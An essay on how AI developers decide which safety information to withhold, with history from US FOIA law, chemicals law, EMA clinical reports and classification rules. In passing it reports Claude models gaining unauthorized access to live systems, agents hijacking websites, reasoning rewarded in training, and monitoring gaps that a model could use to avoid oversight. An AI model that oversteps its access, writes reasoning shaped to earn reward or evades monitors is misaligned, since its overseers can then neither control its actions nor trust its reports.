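# How AI developers define and withhold confidential safety-relevant information

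## What safety information AI developers hold and why they withhold it

Companies that train advanced AI models know things about them that outsiders cannot observe. Some of this is safety-relevant information, meaning anything an informed outsider would need to judge the risk from an AI system or from its developer's conduct. Developers publish some of this information and keep some confidential. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Risk Report* (2026), an account of the dangers of its own systems, with one incident completely blacked out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a Claude model that Anthropic had asked to review the draft rated that incident among the most informative about the models' alignment (roughly, whether they act as intended) and argued that Anthropic could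 have published an abstracted version.

Who decided that the incident was confidential, who can check that decision, and when does the secrecy end?

Anthropic decides what to redact from its risk reports under its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer give each report final approval. The company promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees, and outsiders sometimes see it too. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one section for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, based on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. The policy sets no date or event that ends a redaction.

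### The kinds of information

The most obvious safety information AI developers hold is test results, but a result means little without the method behind it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. None of them thought the model could do the job within three months, even with better tools, but five had first answered that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after a follow-up. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it found the detail about the changed answers in a separate Anthropic document and thought the follow-up might have pressured those five.

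Incident records are the logs and transcripts of what happened when something went wrong. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its account of the incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Members of Congress complained in an August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that Anthropic had not released the logs, and they asked again in a follow-up letter from the same office what the models' reasoning traces showed.

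A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. It is often the best evidence of how the model interpreted its situation. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, Anthropic concluded that Claude had discounted or misread signs that it was on the live internet. An outsider would need the traces to verify that conclusion.

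Developers usually give only an outline of training and architecture details, such as a model's size, structure, data and training process. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a university scorecard, quotes Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4's training data as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data, contractors' work, material from consenting users and data that Anthropic generated. Some training details bear directly on safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) highlighted Anthropic's admission that it had accidentally included chains of thought in reward calculations for an estimated 5.1% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning can learn to write reasoning that looks good, so anyone who wants to rely on its reasoning traces needs to know what share of episodes was affected.

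Safeguard details are facts about which filters and monitors run, where they run and how often they fail. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web traced the gap to a flag meant for internal use, which turned off both blocking and logging. Throughout this period, the statement "the model has biological safeguards" would still have been true of the released product.

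Developers also use models internally that they never release. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed one such model, called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Customers cannot test such a model themselves, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from the developer.

Internal dissent is the safety information that outsiders see least. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to the Claude model's review, senior people had argued on both sides. Readers who know only the final rating may assume it reflects a consensus.

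### Grounds for withholding

Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for keeping information confidential: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It adds that the company's reasons are not limited to these. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers"), contains a similar list. The reasons should be considered separately because each concerns a different harm, and a passage may qualify for withholding under one but not another.

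Trade secrecy protects the developer's investment. Without it, a rival could get for free a training method that took years to find. Developers now have the same worry about chains of thought, because rivals could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Thezvi accepts this as a reason to show users only a less informative version of the reasoning. Anthropic objects to unauthorized distillation for safety as well as financial reasons, since the copy might have the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards.

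When developers withhold information for public safety, they rely on the idea of an information hazard, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2011. An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm or help someone cause it. Examples include a working method for getting past a model's filters and a correct recipe for a pathogen. A stricter version of this reason requires a more direct path from publication to harm. In the February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic justified redacting text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk"; in April, it used the same sentence without "directly".

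Security is a separate reason to withhold information, because disclosure could weaken the developer's own defences. A thief or a model trying to avoid oversight could exploit knowledge of which systems are unmonitored. But reviewers badly need this information too. METR publicly reported that Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agent covered about 10% of use and recommended raising that closer to 100%. Anthropic reviewed the text and allowed this to be published. Security therefore need not justify withholding every fact about a defence.

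Developers may withhold information for national security reasons if a hostile state could use it to do harm. Export controls and other laws can forbid them from disclosing it. Contracts can also forbid disclosure, and a developer that breaks one breaks a promise to a supplier or customer, who may then stop sharing information. However, the developer agreed to the contract and could have asked for different terms.

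Privacy protects individuals such as users, contractors and employees, but it does not obviously cover organisations. The Hungarian site 444 reported in *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt* (2026) that when Anthropic described scientists' misuse of its models for biological research, it withheld the names of the institutes and countries because it said it was unsure of the researchers' intentions. That reason seems fair to the suspects, but it does not fit any of the four grounds in the company's policy very well.

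### Why trade secrecy stretches

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

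The first condition concerns how the owner treats the information. A company that locks a file, limits who can read it and has those readers sign confidentiality agreements largely meets the condition, whatever the file contains. The rule also discourages sharing, since careless disclosure can destroy the protection. Anthropic reserves the right to withhold material even from outside reviewers if sharing it "would endanger our legal right to treat it as confidential". It expects to do this rarely and says that sensitivity alone would not justify withholding material.

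The second condition limits what developers can claim as a trade secret, but only loosely, because potential value counts. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state trade secret laws, lengthy research proving that a process will not work may also have commercial value. An abandoned safety technique could qualify on that reasoning. A bad test score is a weaker candidate if disclosing it would only alarm customers or regulators, because the value has to come from what someone else could gain by knowing or using the secret. Outside a lawsuit, however, developers rarely have to prove that their information meets this condition. METR found that one passage Anthropic had redacted as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive.

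The public's need to know is not a factor in the definition of a trade secret, and the definition sets no end date. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner keeps it secret, whereas a patent expires after about 20 years.

### Ways of withholding

Redaction removes or blacks out a passage in a document that the developer otherwise publishes, leaving a visible sign that something was withheld. For example, in the contents list of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic printed "[Appendix redacted]" just before the part on the security of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Readers can't see what the appendix contains, but they know it exists and can ask about it.

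Paraphrase replaces a precise statement with a vaguer one, and readers can rarely tell. Anthropic used a model to score its training environments for incentives to seek power, and publicly reported that the scan had failed on "a small minority" of them. METR learned privately that the figure was 4%. During Anthropic's review, METR also made a passage of its own vaguer to reveal less about how training had changed between two models, and disclosed that it had done so.

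When a developer delays publishing safety information, it withholds that information during the period when it would matter most. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's own policy required it to publish an analysis of Claude Mythos within a set time, and that it missed the deadline. This is one person's reading of the policy's wording, but it shows why a policy needs to state clearly what event triggers a deadline.

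Restricted access lets selected people read what the public cannot. People with unredacted access, meaning permission to read the full document, usually have a duty not to disclose the confidential parts, so restricted access tends to depend on nondisclosure agreements. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review altogether. Employees also sign nondisclosure agreements.

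Omission means leaving something out without saying so, and it is much harder to detect than a redaction. A redaction is visible and usually labeled, so a reviewer with the full text can check whether the label is honest. An omitted fact is missing from the full text too, so comparing the two versions won't reveal it. METR read the unredacted Opus 4.6 report, assessed every redaction, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out of the report the further information it gave METR privately, and it could not have assessed anything Anthropic never mentioned.

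Finding an omission therefore requires a second source, such as a victim, a journalist, an employee or the underlying logs. According to The Business Times, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it. Even with a second source, outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer concealed a problem or didn't know about it. Anthropic's February risk report did not mention the missing filters on the contractor platforms, and the company later explained that it had not considered those platforms a source of risk. Anthropic tried one check that could catch omissions. It gave the reviewing Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked what the August draft left out. The model spent 24 minutes on the task and acknowledged a conflict of interest, since it was reviewing its own developer's assessment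 of models like itself.

### Taking one test result apart

AI developers run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, such as make biological weapons. In a hypothetical trial, a developer recruits 40 people with basic biology training, gives half of them the model, and asks everyone to plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. Experts grade the plans, and the group with the model scores 1.4 times as high as the group without it. If a developer treats the whole result as one confidential item, the instructions in the plans become a reason to withhold the score too, even though the developer could publish the score without the plans.

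| Part | Ground that fits | What no ground covers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Public safety, for a breakdown showing which steps the model helps with most | The overall score, its margin of error and the threshold for concern |
| Method | Public safety, for a grading guide that lists the correct steps; privacy, for names | Number and background of participants, time allowed, who graded, whether filters were on |
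| Prompts and answers | Public safety, for dangerous content; security, for ways around the filters; contract, if a supplier owns the questions | The topics in general terms and the number of questions |
| Model details | Trade secrecy, for architecture and training methods | Which model the developer tested, and whether it is the one in use |

Developers have the most reason to want to withhold a model's overall score on a weapons evaluation. A high score is embarrassing and might point a would-be attacker to a useful model, but it doesn't reveal how to make a weapon. Readers also need to know the threshold for that score. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, so the same score could cross the old threshold but not the new one. The threshold is material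 because withholding it would change a reader's conclusion about the risk.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts and answers. One good reason, which the table omits, is that published questions can leak into training data and spoil the test for later models. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly trained models on published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour, despite filters meant to exclude them. A developer could fairly keep harmless questions private for this reason and release them when it retires the test. Dangerous answers would have to stay confidential for longer, perhaps for as long as the instructions in them work.

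## How older secrecy rules widened and were narrowed, 1966 to 2019

Most of AI developers' grounds for secrecy come from older law, and the long US argument over the word "confidential" shows how a definition widens. The word appears in the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. Exemption 4, one of the Act's nine exemptions, lets agencies withhold companies' trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and privileged or confidential".

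Under the Freedom of Information Act, courts usually read "trade secrets" to mean technical information directly tied to making a product. Exemption 4's other category, confidential commercial or financial information, is much larger, and Congress never defined "confidential". Regulators hold a lot of safety information, and public access to much of it depends on how that word is read. Varadarajan (2024), in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, gives as examples Boeing's submissions on the 737 Max after two crashes, safety data on a disputed drug, and injury records from Amazon warehouses. When journalists and watchdog groups requested records like these, agencies often cited Exemption 4 in response.

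### The harm test of 1974

The bill that became the Act at first had no exemption for business information. Witnesses from the broadcasting industry and the Treasury objected that companies would use the law to read their competitors' filings. Senators then drafted an exemption for information "customarily privileged or confidential". In the next session they dropped "customarily" without explaining why.

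The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, a guide for federal agencies, describes the main approaches in early court decisions. Some judges protected information if the government had promised to keep it secret. Others protected it if the company did not customarily release it and the agency had agreed to treat it as confidential.

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit replaced these approaches with a test of harm. This federal appeals court in Washington hears many disputes about agencies. A conservation group wanted the audits and annual financial statements of private companies that ran concessions in national parks. The trial judge found that companies would not generally publish such records and ruled for the government. The appeals court accepted that finding but held that a judge must also be satisfied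 that secrecy serves the purpose for which Congress wrote the exemption.

The court identified two purposes and based the test on them. After 1974, commercial or financial information was confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to get needed information in the future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position.

The park companies could not rely on the part about the government's access to information, because they had to file their accounts as a condition of operating in the parks. On competitive harm, the conservation group argued that the companies faced no competition, since they held monopolies for the length of their contracts and had preference at renewal. The court found this argument "very compelling", but it sent the case back so that the government could try to show damage to the companies' other businesses. It added that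 if only some passages were confidential, the trial judge could cut those and release the rest.

A company's wish for secrecy was therefore not enough by itself. Someone had to show a likely harm, and a judge independent of both the company and the agency decided whether it was real. Seven other federal appeals courts adopted the test.

Critics thought the judges had invented the harm requirement. Maier's *The Case Against National Parks* (1983), published in a Justice Department newsletter, attacked the decision. In 1991 a judge on the D.C. Circuit, the court that had issued the ruling, quoted a description of the requirement as "fabricated, out of whole cloth". The critics had a point, because the exemption's text mentions neither competition nor harm. The court had taken both from committee reports and hearings.

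### Safety reports that nobody had to file

A court first narrowed the test in a case about nuclear safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that run American nuclear plants formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. The institute collected candid comments from plant employees about safety problems and circulated its reports on them within the industry. It also gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, on condition that the commission not release them without the institute's consent.

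In 1984 a public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the commission for the reports, and the commission refused. In the lawsuit, the commission conceded that it had ample legal authority to demand the information. This raised the question of how disclosure could deprive the government of information it had the power to obtain.

One answer was that people speak less freely when they expect the public to read what they say. In 1991, a three-judge panel called for testimony from working-level employees about how much confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. But the full court took over the case, set aside the panel's decision, and ruled without that testimony, which might have settled the question.

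In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit voted seven to four to split the definition of "confidential" in two. The court kept the 1974 harm test for information that companies had to give the government. Information that they volunteered was now confidential if it was "of a kind that would customarily not be released to the public" by the supplier. The agency had to prove that custom but did not have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

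The majority's reasoning deserves to be taken seriously. If a regulator discloses information it compelled, it will still receive more, though perhaps of worse quality, whereas people who volunteer information can stop providing it. The judges called it common sense that breaking a confidence would endanger future cooperation. Any system that depends on people admitting mistakes has this problem, and incomplete reports made to a regulator in confidence may do more for safety than a publication requirement that stops people from reporting at all.

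The Critical Mass group replied that the ruling would reward collusion. It alleged that the commission had planned to expand mandatory reporting until the institute offered a voluntary system instead. If so, the regulator and the industry had together kept safety information from the public by making its submission voluntary. The majority answered that nothing in the Act obliged an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. This may be a correct reading of the Act, but it leaves regulators and industry with an incentive to use voluntary reporting to keep information from the public.

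Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented. She objected that no judge would now check whether a company's custom of secrecy was reasonable, so a company could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it until that became customary. Her example was a 1990 case about silicone breast implants, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had tried to withhold animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints that a company had volunteered. The trial court applied the 1974 test and found that the records were not exempt. Ginsburg pointed out that they reflected badly on the product and were the kind of records a company would not customarily disclose.

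The majority claimed that the new test would not have changed the result of any of the court's earlier cases outside this litigation. Ginsburg replied that this proved little because the court had seen few cases about volunteered information.

### Ordinary meaning in 2019

The remaining harm test ended with a dispute about food stamps. A reporter investigating possible fraud for the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in benefits each year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial with expert witnesses, the judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department decided not to appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocery trade association, intervened and took the case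 to the Supreme Court.

The Court ruled for the association. Six of the nine justices held that the Act did not require proof of substantial harm, so the failure to show it at trial did not matter. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Act did not define "confidential", so Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, used dictionaries from the period to find the word's ordinary meaning in 1966, which was "private" or "secret". He called the 1974 ruling a relic of an older way of reading statutes.

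Under the new test, commercial or financial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court said that the owner's private treatment was essential but left open whether the government's assurance was too. Several courts have since decided that it is not, according to *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

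The ruling also ended the distinction between compelled and volunteered information, because the justices saw no good reason to give the word "confidential" two such different meanings. A company that must file a report can now rely on the fact that it normally keeps the information secret. From 1992 until the ruling, only companies that volunteered information could do this.

Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in part, joined by Ginsburg, who was by then on the Supreme Court. He agreed that the "substantial competitive harm" test had demanded too much, but he would still have required some "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. He argued that a law meant to give people information they cannot otherwise get makes little sense if the government can refuse a request just because a company keeps the information private. Gorsuch replied that this was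 a policy argument for broad disclosure and that Congress had also wanted companies to cooperate with federal programs.

The majority has the stronger case on the text. But Breyer's worry about who controls the definition is hard to answer, because most of the proof that information is confidential now comes from the company's own conduct. If a company treats all its bad results as private, that practice becomes evidence for withholding them.

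Agencies can still limit confidentiality claims in advance. The Department of Justice advises that information loses its confidential character if companies submit it after being told that the agency will publish it. A regulator can therefore avoid most later arguments about whether companies customarily keep the information private by writing a clear publication rule. Promising secrecy, or having long kept similar records secret, strengthens a company's claim.

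### Partial repairs by lower courts

A bill introduced in 2019 to restore the old harm test failed. Two appeals courts have since recovered part of it by other routes.

One route is a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, which the Supreme Court did not mention. It lets an agency withhold exempt information only if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. The amendment did not apply to the *Argus Leader*'s request, which was older. After the Court's decision, some trial judges gave the amendment no effect for business information, reasoning that the protected interest was confidentiality itself, which any disclosure destroys.

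In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit appeals court in New York rejected that circular argument. It held that Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial or financial interests, so the agency must foresee harm to those interests, though the harm no longer has to be substantial.

Charles Seife, the requester in that case, still lost. Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, wanted records about a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had approved over the objections of several of its reviewers. The agency released more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions. The court found that the agency had explained the likely commercial harm in reasonable detail. Seife argued that publication would serve public health, but the court answered that the Act has no exception for that.

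Courts have also limited secrecy by reading the word "commercial" narrowly. In 2023 the Washington appeals court considered whether the government could withhold the names of companies that supplied it with pentobarbital, a drug used in executions. The Bureau of Prisons feared that publicity would drive the suppliers out of the market. The court held that information must itself concern trade or profit to count as commercial, and that the chance of public hostility does not make it commercial. Varadarajan reports that trial judges have used similar reasoning to reject secrecy for consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes and for federal contractors' workforce diversity data.

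This could matter a great deal for safety records. The court accepted in 1992 that the nuclear reports were commercial, but some such reports might not meet the narrower definition. Varadarajan favours both repairs but presents them as a promising path that other courts may or may not follow.

### Trade secrecy beyond competition

In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021), trade secret lawyer Charles Tait Graves and law professor Sonia Katyal argue that the Freedom of Information cases are part of a broader change. They argue that trade secret law developed to settle disputes between competitors over business information, and that companies now use it to keep information from journalists, regulators, employees and the public, which they call "trade seclusion".

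Their examples come from areas of law that specialists usually study separately. Companies have claimed confidentiality for aggregated data on workers' injuries. One company sued a whistleblower who had kept files to report a possible violation of financial law. In 2020 the US Treasury Secretary called the identities of businesses receiving pandemic loans proprietary information.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, forces fluid into rock to release oil or gas. After a fire at a fracking site, chemicals leaked into a tributary of the Ohio River and killed more than 70,000 fish. Halliburton took at least five days to tell environmental authorities what compounds were involved, partly because state law protected trade secrets. At least ten states let well operators withhold such secrets even from medical professionals treating people exposed to the fluid.

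Graves and Katyal identify deference to companies as the common cause. The company tells the court or agency why the information is valuable, and an opponent who has not seen the information struggles to contradict it. They distinguish claims over information that is not a trade secret from claims over genuine secrets, such as a chemical formula, where the public's need to know may still outweigh the company's interest in secrecy. A stricter definition of a trade secret would remove only the first kind. For genuine secrets, someone has to weigh the two interests, and as the first section noted, the public's need to know is not part of the definition.

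Kapczynski (2022), a law professor at Yale, argues that several largely forgotten Supreme Court cases from the height of laissez-faire rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know. On this view, a broad disclosure duty would revive an old limit on trade secrecy, and companies would have a weaker argument that it takes away a protection the law has always given them.

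The best reply is that legal protection can make companies less secretive. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that a company that can sue over a stolen secret has less need for extreme precautions and can more safely share information with employees and business partners. Companies may hide more if the law is weaker. The nuclear case supports a similar argument about regulators, since people and organizations that volunteer information may stop if it is no longer kept confidential.

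This reply is strong when the secret is a design or process that a competitor could use, but much weaker for injury rates, because a competitor gains little from stealing them. It also concerns sharing with selected people, which can happen without telling the public anything.

The evidence for a general spread is also limited because Graves and Katyal collected disputes, which cannot show how often companies make excessive claims or how often those claims succeed. Some of the secrecy claims they cite failed. The government reversed itself on the larger pandemic loans within days. A court ordered the release of records about General Electric's talks with regulators over the polluted Hudson River, after finding nothing in them that a business would want to protect for competitive reasons. The 2019 ruling widened the meaning of "confidential" in one statute but did not change the definition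 of a trade secret in ordinary lawsuits. The trend they describe is plausible, and the deference that drives it is well documented, but the size of the trend is unknown.

### Chemical names and the ten-year limit

US chemicals law is a useful test of whether a legislature can narrow secrecy after it has become routine. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it makes a new chemical. Companies often claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. Graves and Katyal cite a government audit which found that companies had marked information as confidential in 95% of new notifications, and a count of 17,585 chemicals whose names the public could not see. Such designations also obstructed two EPA investigators studying DuPont's replacement for a toxic ingredient of Teflon.

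Congress rewrote the rules for chemicals in June 2016. A company must now claim confidentiality when it submits the information, and must substantiate most claims. It must also certify that it takes reasonable measures to protect the information, and that it has a reasonable basis to believe that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm and that others could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering. The harm requirement closely resembles the 1974 test. The Supreme Court removed that test from Exemption 4 in 2019, but the harm requirement remains in chemicals law because Congress wrote it into the statute.

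The EPA must review nearly all confidentiality claims for the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. It normally has 90 days to do so. If it rejects a claim, it notifies the company, which has 30 days to sue before the information becomes public. An approved claim lasts ten years, and the company can renew it any number of times by justifying it again.

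Large exemptions free companies from substantiating confidentiality claims for manufacturing processes, sales information, the names of suppliers and customers, specific production volumes and the full composition of a mixture. The ten-year limit does not apply to these categories either. Some of this is ordinary competitive information, but production volume also helps outsiders estimate how many people a chemical might reach.

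The law protects health and safety studies less than other documents. A company generally cannot keep a study confidential, but it can withhold details that would reveal how it makes a chemical, including the molecular structure if that would reveal the process. The public can therefore receive a toxicity study without learning exactly which substance the researchers tested, and an outside scientist needs the name to look for that substance in drinking water.

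In February 2019 the EPA listed 40,655 chemicals in active use in the United States, of which 7,757 still had confidential identities. That is less than half the older total of 17,585, but the drop overstates how much the reform disclosed. Many of the older secret names belonged to chemicals that were no longer being made, and the EPA moved these to an inactive list without revealing their names. A clearer success came in 2021, when the agency identified 377 chemicals that would lose their confidential status, though many of these names were hardly secret by then because at least one company had already reported the chemical without claiming confidentiality.

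In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, because the EPA had not asked companies about reverse engineering when it required them to justify older confidentiality claims. The earliest claims under the new law reached their ten-year limit only in June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether companies will routinely renew them or let them expire.

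### Clinical reports and published redaction criteria

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, went further in examining individual redactions. Its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, provides for publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine. These reports describe how the company ran its trials and what happened to the patients.

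A company that wants to black out a commercial passage must mark it and explain how disclosure would undermine its legitimate economic interest. The agency published in advance the kinds of information it would not normally accept as confidential. It rejects a redaction if, for instance, the information is already public or the company's explanation is too general. The company can respond, but the agency makes the final decision. A company that still objects has to ask the EU's General Court to stop publication.

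The EMA reported that it accepted only about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in the first year of publication, which began in October 2016. Of some 1.3 million published pages, about 0.01%, or around 130, contained such a redaction.

That is the best evidence that specific criteria and a reviewer can reduce secrecy, but both numbers have limits. The rejection rate depends on what companies asked for, and a company may ask for too much because it has little to lose by asking. The very small share of affected pages counts only commercial redactions, and companies removed far more text to protect patients' privacy.

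The scheme's main failure was that, for about five years, it did not cover most newly approved medicines. In 2018 the EMA stopped taking on new reports for publication as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines during the pandemic and restarted more generally only in September 2023, beginning with medicines containing new active substances. The rules on what companies could withhold had not changed, but the agency had given the work a lower priority.

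European courts supported the underlying approach. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice rejected PTC Therapeutics' claim that clinical study reports should be presumed confidential. The company had to show how releasing particular passages would harm it. This case and Seife's both concerned a drug for muscular dystrophy, and the judges in each required foreseeable harm. PTC lost because it made a general claim about the whole report, whereas the FDA had defended specific redactions.

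### Expiry and appeal for classified records

Outsiders are least able to challenge a claim when it rests on national security, so the US classification system offers a harder test. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, issued in December 2009, barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also required them not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need.

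Under the order, an official who classifies something must set a date or event for its release. The usual limit is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency acts to keep them secret.

The order lightens this burden by listing nine grounds for exemption, such as intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction and war plans. Agencies can keep some records secret for 50 years and, with special permission, for 75. They review files before the deadline to find exempt passages, which takes a lot of work. When Obama issued the order, the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages, and he gave it until the end of 2013 to clear them. In the 2015 fiscal year, according to the government's Information Security Oversight Office, agencies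 reviewed about 87 million pages of historical records and declassified about 37 million, less than half.

People can also ask an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House national security staff. The panel began work in 1996. In its first two decades, it fully or partly overruled the agency on roughly seven in ten of the documents it decided.

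This record is striking because the panel is made up largely of officials from departments that classify information themselves. It suggests that officials with no stake in a particular secret often see less need for it, even when they share the general outlook of those who want it kept. It does not mean that agencies wrongly classify 70% of their documents, because requesters choose which refusals to appeal, and they appeal the doubtful ones. Many of the documents were also decades old by the time the panel saw them, so the original decision to classify may have been right.

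The panel's weakness is its limited capacity. It has typically decided dozens of appeals a year, while its backlog grew past a thousand. A requester with a good case could wait years, and the agency's decision stood in the meantime.

### What depends on legal power

Any organisation can adopt some of these features without a statute. It can publish criteria, give a reason for each redaction and set a date for reconsidering it. A company could also copy the classification order's list of forbidden reasons for secrecy word for word.

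Enforcement depends on the reviewer's powers. The EMA can reject three out of four redactions because companies need its approval to sell their medicines and because it can publish over their objections. The EPA can demand a justification, reject it and release the information unless a court intervenes. The appeals panel can overrule a department because the president gave it that authority, which a later president can take away. The owner of the information could ignore an adviser without such powers, even if the adviser reached the same conclusions.

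Legal power also matters for obtaining information that nobody has offered. A reviewer of redactions can only work from an existing document, and the nuclear operators' institute could choose what to write and whom to show it to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the authority to require the information but preferred cooperation. That choice may well have made the reports franker, but it also meant that the public could not use them to judge the plants or how well the commission was supervising them.

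## What developers stopped publishing, 2018 to 2026

Most AI developers published their research in 2018, though no law required it. Researchers posted papers online, often with the code and sometimes with the trained model, partly because the scientists companies wanted to hire expected to publish. A developer that withheld something was expected to explain why. Over the next seven years the custom of publishing weakened, and developers gave more and more reasons for withholding information.

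### Secrecy as the default

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small California nonprofit that studies the theory of making advanced AI safe, announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. In the announcement, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, gave several reasons, most of them about speed (Nate, 2018). Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, few outsiders wanted them, and MIRI's researchers found that they thought more freely in private.

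The other reason was an unusually vague information hazard. MIRI wanted exact versions of fuzzy concepts such as "optimization", and it could not predict what else those might make possible. Some exact ideas help only with safety. Soares compared these to interval arithmetic, which limits errors by calculating with upper and lower bounds but does not make anything faster. Others might resemble probability theory, which is not needed to run image classifiers but was central to their invention. It could take years to learn which kind of idea MIRI had found, so the institute favoured potentially very long publication delays.

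An outsider can hardly test this argument, because it applies to almost any deep idea. Soares wrote that he was describing his thinking rather than trying to prove that others should follow it. He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get useful criticism and to show donors that its work deserved money, and he expected most of these drawbacks to apply in full. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme had largely failed, and outsiders had very little published work that could help them learn why.

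The public lost little safety-relevant information, since MIRI had no product. But its policy reversed the burden of proof by requiring a justification for release rather than for secrecy. MIRI alone judged whether the justification was good enough, and the policy set no date for review.

### GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI's first well-known refusal to publish was much narrower. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), the training data, and the training code. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper.

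OpenAI said it withheld the full model because someone who had it could cheaply produce misleading news articles, impersonate people online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not claim to know how likely such misuse was. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for discussion and promised to revisit the question in six months. The company also quoted its 2018 charter, which had predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing safety research would become more important.

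Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics in the field reacted mostly negatively. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and suspected a bid for publicity. IEEE Spectrum later quoted the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who found it remarkable how "unremarkable" the technology was.

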